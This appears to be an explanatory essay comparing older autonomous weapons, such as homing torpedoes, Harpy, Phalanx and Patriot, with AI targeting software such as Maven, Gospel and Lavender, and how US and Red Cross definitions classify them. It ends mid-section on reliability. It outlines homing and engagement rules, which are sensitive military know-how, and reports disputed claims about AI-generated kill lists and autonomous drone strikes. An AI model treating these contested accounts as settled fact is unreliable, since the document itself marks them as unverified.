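# AI-assisted targeting compared with older autonomous weapons: reliability, explainability, speed and accountability

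## How older autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems choose their targets

AI-assisted targeting is the use of machine-learning software to help armed forces decide whom and what to attack. The software, called an AI decision support system, searches intelligence, proposes people, objects and places as targets, ranks them, and suggests when to strike and with which weapon. A human then decides whether to strike. Armed forces have used such software since about 2017, and the best-known examples are the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender.

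An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some Second World War torpedoes fit that description, as do the guns that warships have carried against incoming missiles since around 1980. These older weapons follow fixed rules about sensor signals that engineers wrote by hand, and most contain nothing that anyone today would call AI. AI targeting systems, which propose targets to people, appeared some seventy years after the first autonomous weapons. How far the AI systems depart from what armies and navies had long accepted depends a good deal on how each system is engineered to choose targets.

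### The targeting cycle

Armed forces plan attacks in a repeating sequence, the targeting cycle. National doctrines divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals, for instance to stop an enemy's air force from flying.
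2. Staff look for targets that serve those goals, build up a list and match each target with a means of attack. A proposal to attack one particular person, object or place is a target nomination.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the target and attack it.
4. Analysts assess what the attack achieved, and their findings feed the next round.

In practice the phases overlap, and the process sometimes returns to earlier ones. Force is used in phase 3, but the decision to use it may go back to a list someone drew up weeks earlier.

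Autonomous weapons work only in phase 3. A homing torpedo, for example, does not help decide whether submarines matter or which stretch of ocean to search for them. Decision support software nominates and ranks targets in phase 2, tracks them and compares available weapons in phase 3, and helps estimate the damage in phase 4. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting goals as more an aspiration than a fact, though they allow that wargaming software may shape goals indirectly.

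The two kinds of system also differ in what humans decide. With an autonomous weapon, people choose a type of target in advance, such as submarines or radars, and the weapon selects the specific one to attack. With decision support, the software proposes a specific target, and a person approves or rejects it.

### Homing munitions

A homing munition steers itself by something that its target gives off or reflects. Under water that something is nearly always sound.

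The Mk 24, nicknamed Fido, was the first American homing torpedo to enter service. The US Navy listed it as a mine to hide what it was. The Navy asked for it in late 1941, when German submarines were sinking many merchant ships and aircraft were having little success against the submarines. Bell Telephone Laboratories and Harvard University developed competing versions and shared what they learned. In May 1943, seventeen months after work began, a Navy flying boat sank a German submarine with a Mk 24.

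The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes the mechanism in enough detail to follow it through. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around the middle of the torpedo: left, right, top and bottom. The body cast an acoustic shadow, so that a propeller off to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone than in the right one. The circuit amplified the two signals and subtracted one from the other, and the difference drove a motor that turned the rudder towards the louder side. The bigger the difference, the sharper the turn:

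rudder angle ∝ (left signal − right signal)

When the two signals matched, the torpedo was pointing at the noise. The top and bottom hydrophones did the same for depth.

That circuit would have taken Fido to any noisy propeller, including those of Allied ships, so the engineers added a depth limit. After entering the water, the torpedo circled at a set depth until the sound passed a certain strength, and then the acoustic steering took over. If the torpedo climbed above about 40 feet, the depth control took over again, which kept it away from surface ships and surfaced submarines. For a later version, the Mk 27, which submarines fired at the escort ships hunting them, the engineers replaced the minimum depth with a maximum depth so that the torpedo could not dive back onto the submarine that had launched it. The Mk 27 was otherwise nearly the same weapon, apart from some fittings for the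 torpedo tube, so the depth limit largely determined whether the torpedo attacked submarines or ships.

The torpedo could not distinguish a hostile submarine from a friendly one, and nobody could call it back after release, so people had to identify the target beforehand. The aircrew found a submarine, satisfied themselves that it was an enemy, and dropped Fido close enough for the hydrophones to pick up the propeller. As a further precaution, Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when they were hunting submarines together with surface ships.

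Fido was passive, meaning that it steered by the noise its target made. An active torpedo sends out pulses of sound and steers by the echoes. This also works against a quiet target, but the surface, the seabed and stray features of the water return echoes too. The engineers of the Mk 22, a wartime design that never reached production, switched the receiver off for 40 milliseconds after each pulse and then raised the amplification gradually, because the unwanted echoes die away fast. Designers of such weapons typically deal with false targets by working out what distinguishes the false signal from the true one and building that distinction into the hardware. Modern torpedoes combine passive and active homing. According to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025), the American Mk 48 has both kinds of sonar, and the submarine's crew can steer it through a wire;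 if the wire breaks, the torpedo switches to fully autonomous homing.

In the air, heat serves the purpose that sound serves in the sea. The Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile of the 1950s that is still in service in much-altered form, carries an infrared detector in its nose. The pilot points the missile towards an enemy aircraft, gets a tone in the headset when the detector has picked up a heat source, and fires. The missile does not chase the heat directly. It uses proportional navigation, a steering rule that rests on an old sailor's observation: if another ship's bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are going to collide. The missile therefore turns whenever the direction to the target drifts, and by an amount that grows with the drift:

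sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rate at which the direction changes

where N is a constant that the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5. Like Fido's rudder rule, it fits on one line.

In semi-active radar homing, the launching aircraft or ship keeps its radar on the target and the missile steers by the reflection, so the crew stays involved until impact. An active radar missile carries its own small radar, which it switches on for the last part of the flight. An anti-radiation missile emits no signal and steers towards the transmissions of an enemy radar.

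In nearly all of these cases, the person firing has a particular target in view. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s and later exported to several countries, is launched without one. It is a loitering munition, a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead and is built to destroy air-defence radars. Before launching it from a truck, the crew loads a route, a search area and a library of the radar signals that count as targets. The Harpy circles the search area, for hours if necessary, while its receiver compares every radar transmission with the library. When one matches, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the aircraft can pull out and resume its search.

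People set the area, the period and the kind of radar, but they do not choose the individual radar and may not know at launch whether the area contains one. The library is an example of a target profile, the set of sensor features that a weapon's makers or users have programmed it to treat as a target. This kind of profile covers only the radar's signal, not its surroundings, so a radar on a hospital roof matches as well as one in an empty field. The Harop, a later related weapon from the same company, carries a camera and lets an operator choose the target.

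### Automatic defensive systems

Guns and missile batteries that defend a ship or base, by contrast, stay with their operators, and the targets come to them, often too fast for the crew to discuss each one.

Phalanx is the clearest example of an older autonomous weapon. The US Navy began installing it in 1980 to protect ships from missiles that get past all their other defences. It combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer on one mount, and in automatic mode it repeats a sequence of steps.

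The search radar detects an object, and the computer follows it long enough to establish its speed and course. The computer then checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship if it is heading slightly to one side, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust those limits within bounds that the manufacturer set. The computer discards any object that fails any of these checks, ranks the rest by how urgent a threat they are, and hands the first to the tracking radar. Once the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the bullets and the target, the computer measures how far apart they are, and the gun corrects its aim while still firing. When the target breaks up or turns away, the system stops firing, reassesses, and goes on to the next target.

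Phalanx tests an object's motion but not its identity. It does not send the coded radio query, "identification friend or foe", that military aircraft use to recognise one another, so a friendly aircraft that flew at the ship at the right speed would qualify as a target. The crew provide the safeguard: they decide when to put the gun in automatic mode and can order it to hold fire. In manual mode, the system does everything short of firing, then waits for a person to fire.

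The US Army's Patriot, in service since the 1980s, applies the same kind of logic over a far larger area and with more evidence. Its radar tracks many objects at once, and its computer classifies each as a type such as an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, based on its speed, height, flight path and any reply to the identification query. Operators watch the result on screens in a control vehicle. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to show how much can depend on a setting. In manual mode, the system detects and selects the target, but the operator engages it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system also engages the target itself. Both modes use the same radar, computer and classification rules, so it is hard to classify such machines as decision aids or autonomous weapons by their hardware.

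American cruisers and destroyers have used the Aegis combat system since 1983. It links a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and the crew programs it with if-then rules called "doctrine statements". One statement might mark an object as hostile if it comes from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed, and does not answer the identification query. Another might order a missile launch against anything marked as hostile. The captain decides which statements are active, so a destroyer can use different rules in a crowded strait than in open ocean in wartime. The modes range from manual, where people carry out each step of an engagement, to automatic, where Aegis fires at anything that satisfies an active statement unless someone stops it.

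### Hand-written rules and trained models

For every weapon described so far, an engineer could print out the criterion that makes something a target. For Phalanx it would look roughly like this:

engage if (distance is shrinking) and (the object can still reach the ship) and (minimum speed ≤ speed ≤ maximum speed)

Such criteria work when a few measurements are enough to identify the target, but they work badly for finding a truck under trees in a drone video, because nobody can define in pixel values how a truck looks from every angle, in every light and when half hidden.

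Software that advises commanders began with hand-written rules too. As Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI*, recount, military decision support systems go back to the 1970s and at first relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. Machine learning replaced the writing of rules with training. People collect a large number of images and mark in each one where the trucks are. A program with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, makes a guess for each image, and a training procedure nudges the parameters so that the next guess comes nearer to the human label. After enough rounds the developers freeze the parameters. What they have then is a function that takes in an image *x* and gives out a score, and the criterion becomes:

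flag as a truck if score(*x*) ≥ cut-off

People chose the training examples, the labels and the cut-off score, but the system learned from those examples how to score an image. Reading through its parameters does not reveal why one image scored higher than another.

Trained models also need more upkeep. Fido's depth ceiling worked as well in 1945 as it had in 1943. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven, reports that soldiers noticed the recognition software getting worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it for different conditions. The corps made this routine, repeating a cycle of development, testing and feedback every 90 days.

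The distinction between weapons that follow rules and decision-support systems that learn is not always clear. Ukrainian gunners use programs such as Kropyva and GIS Arta, which pass the coordinates of Russian targets to artillery units. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a University of Southern Denmark review of the public evidence, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) could not establish whether systems like these contain AI, and some experts call them traditional software. The evidence that Maven uses AI is clearer.

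### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a small Pentagon team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor. American drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the team's job was to have computer vision software go through it first. Thousands of people labelled the training data. Nadibaidze and her co-authors write that by the end of the year the software was supporting intelligence units in the campaign against the Islamic State. Google worked on the project at first but did not renew its contract in 2018, after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner.

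Maven is still the name of the programme, which includes the recognition models. Maven Smart System is the platform on which soldiers use them. The 18th Airborne Corps shaped much of the platform through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps practised every step from finding a potential target to firing live rounds at a dummy one. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of how the platform works. It draws partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, so it is better evidence of what the system can do than of how people use it under pressure.

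Maven Smart System starts by putting all its data on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the sensors had their own data formats, and analysts used to carry printouts from one terminal to another.

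Recognition models then analyze the imagery. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, describes them as convolutional neural networks, which combine small local patterns, such as edges and corners, to recognize whole objects. The models find and label people, vehicles and equipment, and the user sees each potential target in a yellow box. Blue boxes mark places forces must not strike, such as civilian infrastructure.

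The object detectors that draw these yellow boxes normally give each object they find a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and display only those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off shows more real vehicles, but also more rocks and sheds mistaken for vehicles. CSIS describes the boxes but does not mention scores beside them, so it is unclear how much the operator can see of the model's uncertainty.

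Human analysts confirm or reject the labels. Under the army's procedure, people then decide separately whether a confirmed object becomes a target. Probasco lists the stages the corps rehearsed: finding potential targets, identifying them, locating them, filtering for those that are valid and lawful, prioritizing them, assigning them to firing units, and firing. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. It also lets users choose which recognition algorithms to run on the data.

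Once there is a target, the platform's algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, artillery or other means of attack, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user selects one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Damage assessments go back into the system. One product therefore covers most of phases 2, 3 and 4 of the targeting cycle. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work had previously required eight or nine separate systems.

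Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform software. Users ask the model questions in ordinary English and get back summaries, interpretations and proposed courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. While the recognition models identify objects such as trucks, language models can offer advice on what the enemy may intend and how to respond.

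The supplier of that layer came into dispute in 2026. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude and removed the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though CSIS could not say which of their models, if any, would go into Maven.

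In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, and to move its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. By September the system had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who linked the increase to the war against Iran. The Chief Digital and AI Office has since been renamed. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that outside experts want the renamed office to tell the public more about its work, as its predecessor did.

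The armed force using the software decides how much is left for people to do after they approve a target. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that their platform could pass an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and that the pilot would then only need to release the missile. The company's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop but that the system adapts to how far a military wants to automate, within the law (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

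### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military set up a division in 2019 to produce more targets faster, and described its May 2021 campaign in Gaza as the first AI war. Gospel was already in use then. According to press reports from that year, it generated recommendations that military intelligence researchers developed into targets and passed to the air force. Most of what the public knows about the later systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang examine this material closely, but stress that they cannot verify it and warn against firm statements about which system did what at which stage.

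Gospel processes surveillance data and recommends buildings to attack. According to Abraham, these include private homes of people whom Israel suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military says that the recommendations go to an intelligence researcher, and that operational and legal teams then examine them. Abraham's sources, however, say that staff worked through the recommendations with a checklist and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

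Abraham reports that Lavender covers most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants and scores each from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives, and it searches for other people whose data have similar features. Skynet, an earlier program of the US National Security Agency, similarly scored people in Pakistan by their phone records, travel and contacts to find couriers for terrorist groups.

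Someone has to set the Lavender score above which a person counts as a suspected operative. According to Abraham's sources, that threshold moved, and the list grew or shrank depending on how broadly officers defined membership. A Phalanx crew makes a formally similar choice when it changes a speed limit, but speed is a physical quantity, whereas a Lavender score measures how closely a person resembles people whom intelligence officers had already classed as militants. If those earlier classifications were too loose, the scores will reflect the same error.

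The next steps are the most disputed. In Abraham's account, intelligence staff at first checked a sample of Lavender's output by hand. They stopped after about two weeks, and officers then treated the list almost as an order, verifying little more than that the person was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy, used names from the target lists as input, tracked those people's mobile phones, and alerted operators when one of them had gone home.

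The Israeli military rejects much of this. In April 2024, it denied to The Guardian that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. In June, it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools that help intelligence analysts cross-reference existing intelligence sources" and said that human analysts always identify the targets. The disagreement is therefore about what the software computes as well as how carefully people checked it.

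Nadibaidze and her colleagues cite the suggestion that Lavender's designers meant it as a searchable store of intelligence on persons of interest, and that officers used it to validate targets in the later war. This could reconcile the accounts, and it seems plausible because a database with a ranking function can serve either purpose without changes to its code. But it is hard to test because Abraham's sources are mostly anonymous, the military has released neither the software nor records of its use, and each side has reasons to describe the human role as it does.

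### Drones with a trained model on board

The newest autonomous weapons carry a trained AI model that recognises a target the way Maven's software recognises a truck, but the weapon then attacks the target instead of drawing a box around it on a screen. The main examples at present are small attack drones, chiefly in the war in Ukraine, where both sides have built drones with varying degrees of autonomy since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Nadibaidze et al. add that Russia's AI capabilities turned out to be well below what its officials had advertised.

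This development is a response to jamming. A pilot flies a small attack drone using the video it sends back, and the radio link tends to fail close to the ground and near the enemy's jammers, when the pilot needs it most. Wood and colleagues call it "last mile targeting" when AI takes over at that point, in drones that otherwise have little autonomy or have lost contact with their operators.

In the simplest arrangement, the pilot finds a vehicle in the video and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot is lost. The human has chosen the particular target, much as a fighter pilot does with a Sidewinder missile, and the model only has to track it. But if smoke or a tree briefly hides the vehicle, the software has to find it again, and a model trained to recognise tanks in general may lock onto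 a different tank or something that merely resembles one.

In a more autonomous arrangement, the operator sends the drone to an area and a model searches for targets. The Harpy works the same way, but with a library of radar signals instead of a neural network. The neural network allows a much wider range of targets, because most things worth attacking do not transmit a radar signal but nearly all of them can appear on camera. However, engineers cannot list the images that would make the drone attack, the way they can list the frequencies and pulse patterns that would make a Harpy attack a radar.

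A drone can also use recognition software from another system. DefenseScoop reported that Northrop Grumman's new Lumberjack drone detected targets autonomously through Maven Smart System during a US Army exercise.

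## Where the line between weapon and decision support falls

A drone that detects its targets through Maven, as the Lumberjack did in that exercise, is part weapon and part targeting software, and governments have not agreed on how to classify such systems. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no shared definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, although states have discussed the subject for more than a decade. In the United States, the classification helps determine whether senior officials must review a weapon before the armed forces develop it. A treaty would also need a definition to establish which weapons it covered.

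### The Pentagon's categories

The most detailed definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sorts weapons by what they leave for the operator to do.

The Pentagon counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its 2012 definition had "a human operator". The Pentagon later dropped the word "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it also defined an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same.

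An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. It can fire without anyone's approval. Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor ready to order it to hold fire, is an example.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon still lets it perform many functions by itself, including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has selected, homing in on them, and "timing of when to fire".

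The line between weapon and decision support therefore depends on target selection, which the directive defines as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who has chosen only a type of target, such as "any tank of this model", has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

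A separate clause covers homing munitions. A missile or torpedo that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. By that test, the Fido torpedo was semi-autonomous when an aircrew dropped it next to a submarine they had seen, but it would have been autonomous if they had dropped it where they only suspected there were submarines.

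The directive does not ban any of these categories, though even generals have thought it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, recounts that General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in 2021 that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against a person, and that he thought this was in line with current policy. A news outlet wrongly reported this as official policy. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025) still had to correct the same belief in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends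 on the circumstances.

These definitions may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would contain the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left operators less room for judgement. A search of public sources found no revised text, though one may exist, so the wording quoted here is from January 2023.

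### The Red Cross definition and SIPRI's comparison

In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, the weapon triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that fits a generalized target profile. According to the Red Cross, users do not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and they may not know them.

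The Pentagon's definition leaves out time and place, which matter. A weapon can meet either the Pentagon's definition or the Red Cross's without containing any AI. Blanchard and Bruun, whose own definition draws on the Red Cross's, note that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons and that the UN expert group has mostly not treated AI as essential. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded mines by listing them as an exception, along with munitions that an operator steers by hand.

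Both definitions separate autonomous weapons from all other systems but don't distinguish among those other systems. Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, covers some of them. In their account, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision that people have already made in general terms, whereas decision support shapes one that a person has yet to make. Such software may describe a scene (by flagging a vehicle in a video, for example), predict where enemy troops will move, or recommend which target to attack or which weapon to use.

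The difference between a weapon and decision support is clearest when the system makes a mistake. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If decision support software makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun do not conclude from this that the software is neutral. A program that ranks targets influences which ones a commander sees and considers, so it can affect the decision well before anyone is asked to approve a strike.

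### Four places to draw the line

Under the simplest rule, a system is decision support if a person makes the last decision about a particular target, and an autonomous weapon otherwise. Switching a Patriot battery from manual to auto-fire mode therefore moves it across the line. Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon by this rule, since the crew's last decision is to launch it.

When a pilot marks a vehicle and a drone then locks on to it, the targeting decision still counts as human, even if the pilot has lost contact by the time the drone strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, and software on the drones could adjust the flight path after the radio signal dropped.

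The officer who receives a "Where's Daddy?" alert also makes the last decision, since someone still has to order the strike. Under the rule, so does an officer who approves a nomination without reading it. That answer is correct but not very informative, because it shows only that a person acted last, not whether the person decided anything.

The line can instead be drawn by whether people chose the individual target or only a type of target, leaving the machine to find the individual. This clearly separates Harpy from the lock-on drone. It also distinguishes the newest weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. People had selected the area, and according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets in it.

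But this line puts much targeting software on the same side as Harpy. In Abraham's account of Lavender, Israeli intelligence officers specified a kind of person, through the training examples and the threshold score, and the software produced the names. The operator of a lock-on drone picks out one vehicle in a video image, and so makes more of the choice of target than an officer who accepts a name from Lavender, although the drone is a weapon and Lavender is a database. Patriot is also an awkward case, since its computer picks out the individual aircraft or missile in both modes.

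The words "for engagement" in the Pentagon's definition can sensibly be read to mean that software that identifies a *potential* target has not selected it, because selection happens when an operator accepts the target as something to attack. But under this reading, whether an officer or a program selected a name on a list depends on what the officer did before approving it.

Neither rule has much to say about "Where's Daddy?", because by the time that program came into play, the person was already on a target list. Blanchard and Bruun, who rely on Abraham's reporting, class it as decision support in the phase of carrying out attacks. What it contributed was the moment. In outline, its logic is close to Harpy's:

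Harpy: if a radar signal matches the library, dive at it

"Where's Daddy?": if a listed person's phone is at home, alert the operator

With both Harpy and "Where's Daddy?", people set a condition and the machine monitors for it. When the condition is met, Harpy attacks, whereas "Where's Daddy?" sends a message.

The Pentagon treats timing as a technical matter, so it lists "timing of when to fire" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do alone. This seems right for a missile heading towards a ship, where a second's delay affects little beyond the chance of a hit. It is less convincing for a man whom operators can follow for days, because the timing of the strike also determines who is near him, and at home that is often his family. The Red Cross definition accounts for this better by mentioning time and place, but it applies only to weapons that trigger their own strikes, and "Where's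 Daddy?" does not do that in any account of the system.

The last possible test is whether the system uses a trained model. This puts Patriot and Harpy, which follow hand-written rules, on one side and the lock-on drone and Lavender on the other. "Where's Daddy?" could be on either side, since comparing a phone's position with an address takes no machine learning. The test is a poor way to tell weapons from decision support, because a manufacturer could replace a drone's hand-written tracking software with a neural network without changing what the pilot decides. Outsiders also often cannot find out which kind of software a system contains, as with the Ukrainian artillery programs. A trained model is a reason to ask for different evidence about errors, whether the system is a weapon or decision support.

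The table applies the four questions to the hard cases. Its last column is an interpretation of the directive's wording, not an official ruling. The entries for the two Israeli cases follow Abraham's account, much of which the Israeli military disputes.

| System, as used | Who makes the last decision on the target? | Who picks the individual target? | Who sets the moment? | Trained model? | Category under Directive 3000.09 |
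|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, manual mode | Operator | System proposes, operator accepts | Operator | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot, auto-fire mode | System, unless the operator stops it | System | System | No | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy | System | System, within a type and area that people chose | System | No | Autonomous |
| Drone that locks on after a pilot marks the target | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, except for the final seconds | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
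| Drones near Bakhmut | System | System, within an area that people chose | System | Yes | Autonomous |
| "Where's Daddy?" alert | Operator | Settled earlier, from a target list | Software prompts, operator orders | Unknown | Outside it, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Nomination approved without review | Officer, formally | Software | Officers, or a separate alert | Yes, in Lavender's case | Outside it, unless the software is part of a weapon system |

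Each of the four questions sorts the seven cases differently. The Pentagon's categories refer to selection, but they most closely match the question about the last decision. That question is also the only one that keeps all the decision support together and separates Patriot's two modes. It is therefore the best of the four for telling weapons from decision support, although it handles the case in the bottom row less well.

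### Cases that the definitions sort badly

The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap, even before AI is considered. An autonomous weapon is defined by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is defined by policy, as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril, which can complete an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In 2023, however, its chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which is known in the field as being "in the loop".

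The article accepts that, under the directive, a weapon is autonomous partly because of what it can do and partly because someone has chosen to let it do so. This is a fair defence of the directive, and Patriot's two modes show why some such rule is needed. But it means that a commander can change a weapon's category by changing an order, with no outwardly visible difference. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions from start to finish. Examining the drone would not settle the disagreement, which is about how someone used it on a particular day.

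Specific target groups raise a different problem. A Just Security article describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they may, software has to judge which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, and the operator's selection starts to look like a choice of target type. The article recommends that the Pentagon explain such borderline cases when it updates the directive, and argues that the basic definitions can stay.

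The Harpy's classification can change in the same way. Suppose its crew wants to destroy a particular radar and knows from other intelligence that it is the only one of its type in the search area. Under the clause on homing munitions, the Harpy then looks semi-autonomous, although the aircraft and its library are the same. This is arguably the correct result, because people did choose the radar. But "maximize the probability" sets no minimum for how sure the crew must be, so a crew with poor intelligence may do its best and still have a low probability.

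The Red Cross definition avoids these puzzles by being broad. It applies whether or not a human supervises the weapon, so Patriot in auto-fire mode and a Phalanx shooting at missiles over open sea count as autonomous weapons, as do the drones near Bakhmut. Navies that have relied on such guns for decades may find this unhelpful. The Red Cross addresses this concern by proposing different rules for different weapons within the definition. It would ban those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those designed to attack people, and place limits on the rest. The Pentagon draws a somewhat similar distinction in its review process. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 text exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend unmanned vehicles and target equipment, not people.

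AI-assisted targeting is hard to fit to these definitions mainly because they all apply to a weapon. In Abraham's account, Lavender produces a name, an officer approves it with hardly any check, "Where's Daddy?" reports that the man is home, and an aircraft bombs the address. No single part is an autonomous weapon, since the two programs do not fire anything and a person chooses where the bomb goes. Yet the whole sequence does roughly what Harpy does, in that people specify a type of target and machines supply the individual target and the moment to strike. Just Security raises a related worry that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any one weapon. It finds no clear place in the Pentagon's scheme for "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for software that would plan and carry out actions in several steps.

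Blanchard and Bruun concede that their two groups overlap. They suggest that policymakers classify uses instead of products, based on when people interact with a system, whether it is connected to a weapon, and who has to authorize what. That works for Patriot and the Altius, where a mode or a standing order fixes the human role in a way that can be written down. It would also cover a targeting platform that passes approved targets directly to an aircraft, which someone analyzing only the software might miss.

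Unread approvals are harder, because nobody can specify in advance how carefully an officer will review a target. If a careless approval were enough to make Lavender an autonomous weapon, its classification would change with how rushed the staff were, and no official could apply such a rule when buying the software. Those who want to keep the distinction can therefore say that Lavender was decision support throughout and that, if Abraham's sources are right, officers used it badly. Blanchard and Bruun call such an officer a "passive approver" and treat the problem as a danger of decision support, not a reason to reclassify it. On this view, the remedy is to have officers properly review each target. Whether they can do so depends on how long they have for each one and what the software shows besides a name or a box on a map.

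## Reliability and the record of older systems

How closely an officer needs to check a proposed target depends on how often and in what way the software gets targets wrong. Engineers call a system reliable if it works as intended for a stated time in a stated environment, a definition that Blanchard and Bruun take from an international technical standard. A torpedo that homes well in deep water may be useless in a noisy harbour, so a reliability percentage means little without the time and environment it applies to.

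Older autonomous weapons have hit the wrong target, or missed the right one, for three reasons. Some malfunctioned, some worked as designed but followed a bad rule, and others gave correct information that people misread. Only a malfunction is clearly a failure of reliability, so a weapon can pass every test and still kill the wrong people. A bad rule is also a failure of reliability if "as intended" means what the commander wanted, but not if it means what the written specification says. A misreading does not count against the machine.

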